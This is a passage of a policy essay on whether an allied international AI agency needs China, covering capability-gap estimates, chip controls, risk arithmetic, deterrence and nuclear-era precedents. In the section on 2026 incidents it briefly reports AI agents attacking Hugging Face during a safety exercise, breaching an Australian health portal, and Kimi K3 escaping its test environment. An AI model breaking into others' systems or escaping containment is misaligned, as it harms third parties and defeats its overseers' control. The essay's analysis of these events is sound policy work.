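Researchers usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months. They score a Chinese model, find the first American model to reach a similar score, and count the time between the two releases. CAISI combines many test results on one scale, where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks of a given difficulty, a model 400 points above it should solve about 91 percent. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, also combines many benchmarks into a single index.

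AISI tested the models only on hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, then had the model attack a simulated company network in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The table also includes a CAISI result on DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, and Barry's comparison in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The two CAISI figures for GLM-5.2 are based on the release dates of the American models it matched.

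| Source | Chinese models | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best at each date, 2023 to 2025 | General | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
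| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, so Chinese developers seem to have gained ground in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models from any country have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January. However, GLM-5.2 matched American models from before April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought unusually large advances in hacking. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those advances. Comparisons based on release dates also leave out systems that companies still use only in-house.

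Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, looked much closer to the frontier. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It also ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it had dropped to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models.

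Kimi K3's hacking results were weaker. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average on AISI's simulated network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the most capable closed models. When given 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, whereas the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. An agency's timetable should depend more on dangerous skills like these than on a model's general ranking.

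Bloomberg Intelligence found a much smaller gap, putting the American lead at 3 percent in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). It compared scores on the benchmark LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. But when the leading models all score above 80, a few points can represent months of work. On the Artificial Analysis index in late November, the best Chinese model was 18 points below the best American one. Part of that gap comes from a recent change in method that moved Chinese models slightly further back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Six months is a reasonable working figure for the lag, though it could easily be four or nine for a particular skill.

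The gap in computing power is wider. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance in its dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The dataset covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. It assigned machines to countries by location, so a Malaysian data center that trained a Chinese company's model would not have counted as Chinese. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that more electricity can't make up for China's shortage of advanced chips and memory.

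### What a delay would gain

Suppose the agency's members agree to hold back a dangerous capability for D months. China has signed nothing, trails by L months and doesn't slow down. Without the agreement, the capability would appear at month 0. With it, the members release the capability at month D or a Chinese company does so at month L, whichever comes first. At most, the world gains

delay = min(D, L)

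If the members delay for 12 months (D = 12) and lead China by six (L = 6), the world gains six months. For the second half of the year, the members would be holding back something China already had, and they would end the year six months behind. If they delay for three months instead (D = 3), the world gains all three and the members keep half their lead.

Qian quotes a passage in which Amodei accepts the same limit, that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before they felt able to slow down, and no one had a clear answer. If the members of an allied agency always want a larger lead than they have, they will never start the pause that the agency is supposed to make possible.

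The members can't keep repeating the pause, either, because a six-month pause uses up a six-month lead. When the next dangerous capability appears, L will be close to zero unless American companies have pulled ahead again.

Six months would be useful for some purposes. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. An electricity company could replace a lot of vulnerable software in that time. But making superintelligence safe would probably take much longer, and Lifland expects it to need many years of slowdown.

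The formula also assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on what the members do. Chinese developers might slow down if they had fewer new American models to copy, or Beijing might see an opportunity and spend more. The members would have to guess L before they began, and they could check the guess only by watching what Chinese companies released.

### How chip controls change the gap

The members could try to raise L by restricting China's supply of chips. If L rose from six months to nine, a twelve-month pause would gain nine months.

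The effect of the export controls so far is hard to measure. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Chinese models have since stayed within 14 months of the frontier. That doesn't prove the controls failed, because nobody knows how small the gap would have been without them. Smuggling has certainly weakened the controls. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders can see little of the trade.

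Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries, which requires no smuggling. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule against this, which took effect three days later. Companies headquartered outside the United States now need a license to send these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule also covers certain overseas data centers that remotely provide Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Some operators that already do this must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and officials will decide case by case. The rule's effect on Chinese models won't be clear until well into 2027.

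Early reports suggest that US limits on computing could have a large effect on some Chinese AI companies. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas computing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which carried the story, says this could push Kimi K4 to around mid-2027. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026 and may now need until the first quarter of 2027 or later, though American safeguards against copying had already delayed the model. These estimates come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's assumes a complete cutoff, although the company is trying to rent more computing power in Europe.

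According to Tom's Hardware, the controls and safeguards together could widen the gap to nine months, from the three to six estimated in September. If so, the members of an allied agency would gain three to six extra months, provided they were willing to pause for that long.

But L depends on the fastest Chinese developer. Consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centers full of Nvidia chips, while other companies train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. A rule that halved Moonshot's pace would gain the members little if DeepSeek did not slow down. DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips, and Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

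Huawei's AI chips are far behind Nvidia's. Its upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin can do 35 to 50 quadrillion, according to Tom's Hardware. The Ascend also has half as much memory and moves data to and from it at about a fifth of the speed. China could partly compensate by using far more chips, if its factories could make enough of them.

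L could also fall if Washington changed its policy. Head Topics reports that in November Trump suggested Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. An agency whose plan relied on a nine-month gap would need some assurance that the United States, its largest member, wouldn't narrow that gap by selling chips to China.

### Strict rules for some or looser rules for all

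In the delay example, China's position outside the regime is fixed. The founders also have to decide whether bringing China in is worth accepting a less strict regime, and an example with invented numbers shows how close that decision could be.

Assume that developers in the member countries create a 4 percent risk of catastrophe each year and Chinese developers create 2 percent. The founders can choose between two charters:

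| | Risk from members | Risk from China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agency | 4% | 2% | About 6% |
| Strict rules without China | 1% | 2% | About 3% |
| Looser rules with China | 2% | 1% | About 3% |

The strict charter, which excludes China, cuts the members' risk by three quarters but doesn't reduce China's. The looser one, which includes China, halves both. Either way the total is 3 percent, so with these numbers including China is better only if the common rules cut risk by more than half. If a consensus conference weakened those rules until they cut risk by only a third, the total would be 4 percent, and the members would have been better off without China.

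An allied agency makes most sense while China is well behind. If Chinese developers also created a 4 percent risk, the strict charter would leave 5 of the 8 percentage points of total risk, and common rules would do better if they removed more than 37.5 percent of it. If China's share were 1 percent, common rules would have to remove more than 60 percent.

Neither charter contains the risk in any ordinary sense. At 3 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is about 26 percent, compared with about 46 percent at 6 percent a year. Supporters of the allies-first option would reply that the strict charter is only a beginning. If China accepted it after three years and also cut its own risk by three quarters, the total yearly risk would fall to 1.5 percent and the ten-year risk to about 18 percent. People who want China in from the start can similarly argue that the looser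 rules would get stricter as the members learned to trust one another. Both arguments depend on a later negotiation that might fail.

The example also leaves out how each side affects the other. If strict limits on American companies encouraged Chinese ones to hurry and take more chances, China's risk might rise from 2 to 3 percent, and the strict charter would lose a third of its benefit. If Chinese companies adopted the members' tests to sell abroad, their risk might fall without Beijing signing anything. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to put real numbers in the table.

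### What the 2026 incidents show

The best evidence that an agency without China would still be useful is American companies' accidents, especially the breach of the Australian health portal and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a safety exercise in July.

China's membership would have made no difference in either case, because an agency of the United States and its allies would have covered both the developer and the victim. Its inspectors could have checked before the July exercise whether the agents could reach the internet. It could also have required OpenAI to report the Australian breach within hours and given Australia the right to receive the warning.

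American regulators could have inspected the July exercise by themselves, so the Hugging Face case is mainly an argument for stricter rules in the United States. The Australian case is a stronger argument for an international body, because no American law gives a foreign government the right to a prompt warning.

The record of accidents is probably also skewed toward American companies. They run the most capable agents, and several have disclosed what went wrong, while Chinese companies may have had accidents that outsiders never heard about. Chinese models can do similar things. Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment in Britain, and the one simulated network attack that it completed shows that it can break into a small, poorly defended company without human help. If Chinese developers are six months behind, then by early 2027 they would have agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

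None of these accidents was a catastrophe, so they are only indirect evidence about catastrophic risk. But they count against the claim that rules are useless unless they bind everyone. As long as American companies lead, rules that bind only them still cover the world's most capable agents, which were already breaking into other people's computers in 2026.

### Deterrence instead of an agency

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to restrain China that doesn't require it to sign an agreement. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) assumes that no great power would let a rival build an AI system that could dominate it, because the rival might threaten everyone else by using the system as a weapon or by losing control of it. Each power would therefore sabotage any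 rival project that came too close to building one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence in which rival governments would sabotage each other's attempts to gain a decisive lead in AI. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. A government would begin by spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and bomb the data center as a last resort. If both governments expect this, neither gains much by racing for a decisive lead.

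For conflict between states, the threat to disable a project has an advantage over an allied agency, because it puts pressure on China whether or not China agrees to any rules. It could also help with the delay problem, since a Chinese company might not reach the capability at month six if Beijing believed that Washington would disable a Chinese project that crossed a certain line. But the members would have to accept that China could make the same threat against American projects.

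Deterrence does little to prevent misuse by third parties, since sabotage comes too late once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model. To address that risk, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on other measures, such as tracking chips, protecting weights from theft and building safeguards into models. It also predicts that the United States and China will share an interest in keeping dangerous systems away from terrorists.

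The main weakness is that a state must know when its rival has gone too far. A dangerous training run is harder to recognize than a missile launch because it may look much like a harmless one, and better algorithms could let a developer finish it with fewer chips in a less conspicuous building. A government may act too late if it waits for proof, or start the war it wanted to prevent if it acts on suspicion. Sabotage would also usually delay the project by only months, because the engineers could restore a saved copy and continue somewhere else.

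Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the powers to make clear in advance which projects would provoke which response, and to build large data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Washington would have to discuss at least the first measure with Beijing. Their plan would therefore still require negotiating with China, even though China would not need to join an agency. It would also work better with a staffed incident line, so that a government whose data center had caught fire could ask what had happened before it retaliated.

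## What happened when the Soviet Union and China were in or out at the founding

Nobody can test in advance whether helping to write a charter would change how China treats it. The closest evidence comes from earlier international bodies, many of them nuclear, that were founded with or without the Soviet Union or China. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the obvious precedent for making a rival a founder, though not a clear-cut one, because Western governments had already drafted most of its charter when the Soviet Union joined the talks.

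### The Baruch Plan and the uranium monopoly

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, of which the Soviet Union was a member. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, and no great power could veto its punishments. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the Soviet Union replied within a week with a proposal that reversed the plan's order. Governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and then discuss controls.

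In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed reports and inspections similar to those most countries accepted two decades later, except that they would also have covered the two great powers. The United States and its allies thought them too weak. The commission gave up in 1949 after about 200 sessions. Soviet participation was not enough to get agreement on a plan that asked for more than Stalin would ever give, and Fischer thinks many other governments would have refused it too.

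Meanwhile, the United States, Britain and Canada tried something like today's chip controls. An American delegate suggested that the allies acquire so much of the world's uranium that other countries "must pay the price of admission" by giving up nuclear weapons. For several years the three bought almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, though the head of the American bomb project had expected it to need as long as 20 years. In 1963 South Africa broke with the other suppliers and sold uranium to France without requiring inspections. The allies' control of supplies did not last, and it never persuaded the Soviet Union to join any agreement.

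### How the Soviet Union became a founder of the IAEA

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to act as a bank for fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. The nuclear powers would contribute material from their stockpiles, and other countries would draw on it for peaceful uses. Eisenhower hoped these contributions would slowly shrink the American and Soviet arsenals. He told the UN that the work could begin without a complete system of worldwide inspection, which had been the point of disagreement in 1946. *Inspectors for Peace*, the Arms Control Association's review of the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich's book on the agency, says his speech did not mention safeguards, the checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

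Moscow was dismissive of the plan at first. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first, and he objected that the plan would spread bomb material around the world. Gerard Smith, an American official, later recalled having to explain to the US secretary of state that Molotov was the better informed of the two.

On 1 May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would create the agency with or without Soviet participation. It then began to redesign the agency, because a bank of nuclear material to which only one superpower contributed could not shrink both arsenals. In November the American ambassador to the UN suggested a clearing house instead, which would pass on requests for nuclear material without storing any. Without China, an AI agency might similarly change from limiting development to testing models and writing standards.

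In early 1955, the United States, Britain, France and five uranium producers (Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal) started negotiating in Washington. They intended to agree on a text and open the agency before inviting anyone else, which is close to the allies-first option.

On 18 July 1955, more than fourteen months after Washington's announcement, the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks. Supporters of the allies-first option can reasonably argue that American readiness to go ahead helped change Moscow's mind. But Fischer thinks the agreement would have been inconceivable in the last years of Stalin, who died in 1953. Washington and Moscow were also starting to compete for influence by offering reactors to other countries, so an agency that distributed nuclear aid was probably awkward to boycott.

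The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined the drafting group in February 1956. In about eight weeks the twelve governments finished the charter, which they called the Statute. They kept the structure of the Western draft but made some important changes:

- Security. At the Soviet Union's request, the agency must report questions of international peace and security to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.
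- Seats. India devised a formula that gave lasting places on the agency's board to the states most advanced in nuclear technology, in the world and in each region, without naming them.
- Inspection. The Americans proposed much more detailed rules than the eight-nation draft contained, and most of these survived. India obtained a phrase that confined inspectors to matters relevant to the particular project.

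The inspection rules therefore became more detailed after the Soviet Union arrived, which is evidence that a rival's presence doesn't always weaken a charter. Moscow did try to limit the agency's budget and powers, but India opposed inspections more strongly. Roehrlich's article *The Cold War, the developing world* describes American–Soviet understanding during the talks as "at times strikingly good", while uranium producers and future aid recipients often opposed each other as blocs. In a 2023 talk, summarized in VCDNP's *Inspectors for Peace*, she said that North–South conflict marked the negotiations even more than East–West conflict.

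Eighty-two states met in New York that September to approve the text. The twelve had also drafted the conference rules, under which any amendment needed the support of two-thirds of the participants. A Soviet proposal to require a three-quarters majority for the agency's budget failed. Thailand, evidently with American encouragement, added a clause that allowed a state to request inspection of its own nuclear activities. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections in most of the world, though some delegates had found it naive because they couldn't imagine a government asking to be inspected.

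The conference approved the Statute unanimously in October 1956, fifteen months after the Soviet Union agreed to take part, and the Statute took effect the following July. Persuading other countries would have taken some of those fifteen months anyway, so admitting the Soviet Union probably delayed the agency by less than a year.

The charter was also easy for Moscow to accept. Joining obliged a state only to pay its share of the costs. A member had to admit inspectors only if it received the agency's help or asked for inspection, so the Soviet Union could keep them out of its weapons plants. The founders of an AI agency with inspection powers would be opening their own companies' data centers to inspectors, so China would have more reason to fight over the charter's wording than the Soviet Union had in 1956.

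### Six years of obstruction, then support

Within days of the Statute's approval, Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt and the Soviet Union invaded Hungary, which ended the good mood. Soviet delegates resented that the United States had chosen an American to run the agency, and they described safeguards as a spider's web for throttling the nuclear progress of developing countries. The board met 84 times between October 1957 and the end of June 1958. It held 25 meetings on whether to recruit the first staff for the safeguards division.

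The board decided by majority vote, with no vetoes, and the Soviet bloc could count on about three of its 23 seats. The bloc therefore couldn't stop the inspections, but it could help to delay them for years. Inspections began in 1959 with three tons of uranium that Canada had sold to Japan, and the first general rules, adopted in 1961, covered only research reactors. When the members elected Sigvard Eklund of Sweden as director general that year, by 46 votes to 16, the Soviet delegate walked out and said he would not answer Eklund's letters.

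The United States did at least as much damage to the IAEA. By the end of 1959 it had signed nuclear cooperation agreements directly with 42 countries, which gave them little reason to go through the agency. In 1958 it also agreed that six Western European countries could rely on inspectors from their own organization, EURATOM. The American member of the IAEA's board had warned Washington that this might destroy the agency. The United States had written more of the Statute than anyone else, so its conduct does not support the idea that states are loyal to rules they helped write.

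The Soviet Union began to support safeguards in 1963. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the superpowers close to war, and both now worried about who would get the bomb next. France had tested one in 1960, China was about to, and French, German and Italian politicians had discussed whether West Germany and Italy might follow. Preventing the spread of the bomb became a shared goal, and the United States and the Soviet Union led the agency together for most of the next two decades.

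Their main achievement was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check. According to the Wilson Center's *Inspectors for Peace*, a summary of Roehrlich's book, the agency took on its far-reaching inspection role only then, thirteen years after it opened.

Founding membership probably helped the Soviet Union carry out its change of policy faster, because it already had a seat, experienced delegates and a say in the agency's procedures, whereas an outsider would first have had to apply. But the fear of more nuclear states, and of a German bomb in particular, explains the change better than any Soviet part in the drafting. The same fear could have led the Soviet Union to join in 1963 if it had stayed out in 1957. The agency would then have had six quieter years, though more countries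 in the East and South might have treated it as a Western club without Soviet membership.

Eisenhower's bank never worked. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and the Soviet Union 50, and almost none of it reached Vienna. In *Looking back*, Fischer counts four main tasks Eisenhower intended for the agency and finds that by 1957 none was likely to be achieved soon. The chief task, reversing the arms race, was also the one that most needed the Soviet Union, and Soviet membership was not enough to achieve it. This failure is a reason to doubt that China's signature would produce limits on training.

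Roehrlich instead attributes the agency's eventual success to its dual role of promoting and policing nuclear energy. Poorer countries accepted inspectors partly because they wanted the reactors, isotopes and training. If she is right, what an AI agency offers its members may matter more than who drafts its charter.

### Other bodies that Moscow joined, left or ignored

Soviet delegates took part in the 1944 Bretton Woods conference that designed the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. A country's votes depended on its financial quota, and the Soviet Union was to have the third largest. Its delegates also won a clause that let a member change its exchange rate without approval if this did not affect other members' international transactions. The Soviet Union then declined to ratify, and Russia joined only in 1992. If governments wait for China before holding a charter conference,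 they could likewise make concessions in the text and still not get China's signature.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) began without the Soviet Union, which pulled out of the 1944 founding conference in Chicago at the last moment. The Soviet Union joined in 1970, when its airline was already flying to New York. It accepted a system others had built because its aircraft needed to land in their countries. ICAO's council adopts standards by a two-thirds majority, but a country that can't comply may declare that its own rules differ. This right made the system easier for the Soviet Union to accept, but an AI agency could hardly let a member opt out of a limit on development.

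The Soviet Union was a founding member of the World Health Organization (WHO), with one vote like every other member, but it still walked out in 1949, within a year of the organization's opening. The WHO remained open to its return, and it came back in 1957. The next year its deputy health minister proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, and the Soviet Union went on to donate large quantities of vaccine. The disease was gone by 1980.

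The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the most encouraging Soviet case. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The following year the Soviet Union, the United States and five other exporters began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and under which safeguards. They worked by consensus and published common guidelines in 1978. The group was small, and both superpowers wanted to restrain third countries more than they wanted to restrain each other. Washington and Beijing may have a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI models away from terrorists.

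### China on the outside

Beijing was at first kept out of the IAEA and later stayed out by choice. At the 1956 conference the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and India argued that the People's Republic should represent China, but the United States had the votes to keep the seat for the government in Taiwan. That government held the seat until 1971, when the agency's board followed the UN General Assembly and recognized Beijing. China then waited twelve years to apply, though it tacitly allowed the agency to keep inspecting nuclear sites in Taiwan during that time. The other members quickly approved its application.

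India's formula for board seats helped the agency absorb a latecomer. The Statute gave seats to the most advanced nuclear states without naming them, so China had an obvious place once the top group had grown. An AI charter could similarly reserve seats for the states whose companies build the most capable models. Beijing might still want a firmer promise, because the board has stretched the formula for political reasons. In 1977 it replaced South Africa with Egypt, whose nuclear program was very modest, because of opposition to apartheid.

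China rejected the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Beijing called it a fraud because it came just before China was ready to test. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. Each of the treaty's three original parties can veto amendments, so China would have had little chance of changing the terms by joining later.

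The NPT offered China better terms. It recognizes every state that tested a weapon before 1967 as a nuclear power, and this included China even though China had no part in the drafting. China still took 22 years to join. While outside the treaty, it secretly agreed to build a reactor in Algeria and, according to American officials and the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, gave Pakistan a bomb design and enriched uranium. Pakistan kept its weapons after China signed, which shows that an outsider can do harm that lasts after it joins.

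China's conduct did not change immediately after it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. In 1995 a Chinese state company sold about 5,000 centrifuge magnets to Pakistan's enrichment program. After American pressure, China promised in 1996 not to help nuclear facilities that had no safeguards, and it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. Treaty membership gave other governments a standard to hold China to, but they still had to press China to meet it.

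China's entry into the world trade system is the best evidence that a latecomer will accept demanding terms. China applied in 1986 to rejoin the system, which the Nationalist government had left in 1950. In practice, the members decided by consensus, so each could hold out for concessions. China cut its average tariff from over 40 percent in the early 1990s to about 15 percent and joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001. It also accepted conditions that the founders did not face, such as a twelve-year rule that let other members restrict a surge of Chinese imports under an easier test than usual.

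Supporters of the allies-first option hope for roughly this outcome. China badly wanted secure access to the members' markets, and the members were willing to grant it in return for reform. An allied AI agency would need an equally attractive offer, and it might not have fifteen years to negotiate with a rival that is six months behind.

The table compares the cases. Delays run from the date the body or treaty took effect, except for the WTO, where they run from China's application.

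| Case | At the founding | Voting rule | Delay to membership | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Soviet Union in the talks | No veto on punishments | Never agreed | No agency |
| IMF and World Bank | Soviet Union helped draft, did not ratify | Weighted by quota | 46 years, as Russia | Worked without it |
| ICAO | Soviet Union out | Two-thirds for standards | 23 years | Accepted others' system |
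| WHO | Soviet Union in | Equal votes, two-thirds on major matters | None, but away 1949–1957 | Later led on smallpox |
| IAEA | Soviet Union in, after a Western draft | Majority, two-thirds for the budget | None | Obstruction, then support |
| Nuclear suppliers | Soviet Union in | Consensus | None | Common export guidelines |
| Test ban, 1963 | China out | Original parties can veto amendments | Never joined | Tested in the atmosphere until 1980 |
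| IAEA | Beijing out | As above | 26 years | Took a seat on the board |
| NPT | China out | Nuclear powers can veto amendments | 22 years | Aided Pakistan before and after joining |
| WTO | China out | Consensus in practice | 15 years | Accepted stricter terms than founders |

### How much weight the cases can bear

The Soviet Union took part in five of the six negotiations or foundings the table lists for it, all except ICAO. Its behavior ranged from walking out to taking the lead, and its goals at the time predict that behavior better than whether it had helped draft the text. It obstructed safeguards while it saw them as a Western tool and supported them once they could restrain West Germany. China's record in the WTO and the NPT similarly suggests that a great power can accept a text it did not write if the benefits are large enough or the text already gives it the status it wants.

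These cases therefore only weakly support the claim that China must be a founder. They also count against planning to add China later, because the outsiders that did join took between 15 and 46 years. Part of China's delay at the IAEA was due to deliberate exclusion, which an AI agency could avoid, but Beijing still waited twelve years after that exclusion ended.

The Soviet Union joined the IAEA talks much faster, and the way it joined suggests a compromise. The United States began the talks with its allies, announced that it would go ahead with or without the Soviet Union, and let the Soviets in while the text could still be changed. The Soviet Union could claim to be a founder, and the West kept most of its draft. Allied governments could try the same with an AI charter by setting a date for China to join the drafting before anyone signs. This might not work with China, since the Soviet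 Union was joining an agency that would mainly inspect other countries.

Ten cases are few, and they overlap. The IAEA, the NPT and the suppliers' group covered the same technology and involved largely the same officials, so they are not three independent tests. Most of the ten are also bodies that survived. Any proposal that diplomats dropped in private because Moscow or Beijing was bound to refuse left no treaty to compare, and its absence makes both early and late membership look easier than they were.

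A slow regime also works better for nuclear material than for software. Uranium comes from mines and passes through large plants, and inspectors can weigh it, so a theft leaves a measurable shortfall. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, and the copy can reach a hundred countries within a day. The IAEA could still count uranium in the countries it inspected during the 26 years before China joined, but an AI agency that waited even five years for China could not recover the open-weight models that Chinese companies had released in the meantime.

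## How China behaves in UN technical bodies and consensus forums

Most of the founding cases date from a time when China was poor or absent. It now has a seat in nearly every UN body, so its recent conduct is a better guide to how it would behave in an AI agency. Those who want to keep China out of the drafting are afraid it would block or weaken decisions. China has done both, most persistently over marine reserves in Antarctica. But it has also kept some demanding agreements, and since 2025 the United States has opposed more international texts on AI than China has.

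### How voting rules produce dilution and deadlock

Suppose four members are deciding how strict a rule on frontier AI should be, and no agreement counts as 0. They want a strictness of 8, 7, 6 and 3. Each accepts any proposal that is closer to its wish than 0 is, so a member that wants x accepts a proposal s if

|s − x| < x, or 0 < s < 2x

The member that wants 3 accepts anything below 6, and the member that wants 6 accepts anything below 12. If all four members must agree, nothing above 6 can pass. If three votes are enough, the three stricter members can adopt anything below 12, including 7, which would suit all three.

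When every important party must agree, and each judges a measure only on its merits, they can go no further than the least enthusiastic party will accept. The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal called this the "law of the least ambitious program" in a 1980 book on fisheries. The others can try to get past this limit by offering the reluctant party money, technology or a concession on another subject, so that it no longer judges the measure on its merits alone.

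Deadlock tends to come later, once the members have a rule. Suppose they settled on 5 and the rule stays in force until they change it. The member that wants 3 will refuse any increase and the others will refuse any cut, so the rule stays at 5 under unanimity. If three votes out of four were enough, the members could raise it to just under 7. If the rule expires after ten years, the members return to 0 and have to win the reluctant member's consent again.

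Majority voting also has a limit. If the three stricter members adopt 7, the result is four points from what the fourth member wants, while no agreement would be only three points away. The fourth would therefore rather quit, or stay and ignore the rule. So outvoting a great power achieves little unless it would lose something by leaving.

### Antarctic reserves

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources has 27 members, including China, Russia, the United States and the EU, and decides by consensus. In 2009 it promised a network of marine reserves. It has created only two, the last a decade ago, according to The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas*.

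China helped create the larger reserve, in the Ross Sea. It opposed the American and New Zealand plan at first, then agreed in 2015 after the sponsors added a zone where ships could catch krill for research. Russia agreed a year later. The reserve covers about 1.55 million square kilometers and bans fishing in nearly three-quarters of it. To win agreement, the sponsors had shrunk the reserve and accepted a 35-year term.

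Concessions have not worked since. Prothom Alo's *Despite record low ice, nations again fail to agree Antarctic reserves* reported that the sponsors of other large reserves scaled them down in 2017 to win support, but China and Russia kept blocking them, including at a special meeting in Chile in June 2023. Russia was often the more stubborn of the two. At a 2022 meeting, both opposed three reserves that the other 25 members supported, but the United States afterward blamed only Russia, according to The Independent's *Russia, China block plans for Antarctic marine protections*.

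China's own interests became more obvious in 2024. The commission limits the krill catch in the Atlantic sector to 620,000 metric tons a year, and a second rule spread that catch across the region to protect the penguins and whales that feed there. China and Russia refused to renew the second rule, so ships could take the entire catch in one place, as Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy describe in *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty* (2024). Goldsworthy said in Dialogue Earth's *Fishing rows leave Antarctic protections dead in the water* that China had arrived with a larger krill fishery as its priority. The following year, the fleet caught its quota so fast that the fishery closed early for the first time (Marine Technology News, *CCAMLR Talks End Without Consensus on Krill Fishing*, 2025).

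In October 2026 China and Russia again blocked a reserve near the Antarctic Peninsula, this one covering 456,000 square kilometers. Chinese ships had taken 37 percent of the krill catch in 2025, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on new marine protected areas*. China also proposed its own reserve, covering 127,000 square kilometers where nobody catches krill, according to anti-fishing campaigners quoted in Daily Maverick's *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (2026). It would lapse after 20 years unless all 27 members agreed to renew, amend or replace it. The Ross Sea reserve also has an end date, according to UA.News' *China proposes 127,000 km² Antarctic reserve*, but China wants the rules to require limited terms for all new reserves.

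This record supports the fear of deadlock better than anything else China has done, but it also shows that consensus can protect a strict rule. Norway failed to get a higher krill limit in 2026 because members that favor conservation also have a veto. The catch limit survived because it had no expiry date, while the rule on spreading out the catch needed renewal.

### India, Taiwan and a new internet protocol

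The Nuclear Suppliers Group also decides by consensus. India applied to join in May 2016, and most members, including the United States, supported it. At the group's meeting in Seoul that June, China led the objections, on the grounds that India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Several smaller countries, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, also had doubts. The group did not admit India at the meeting, and India was still not a member in 2025.

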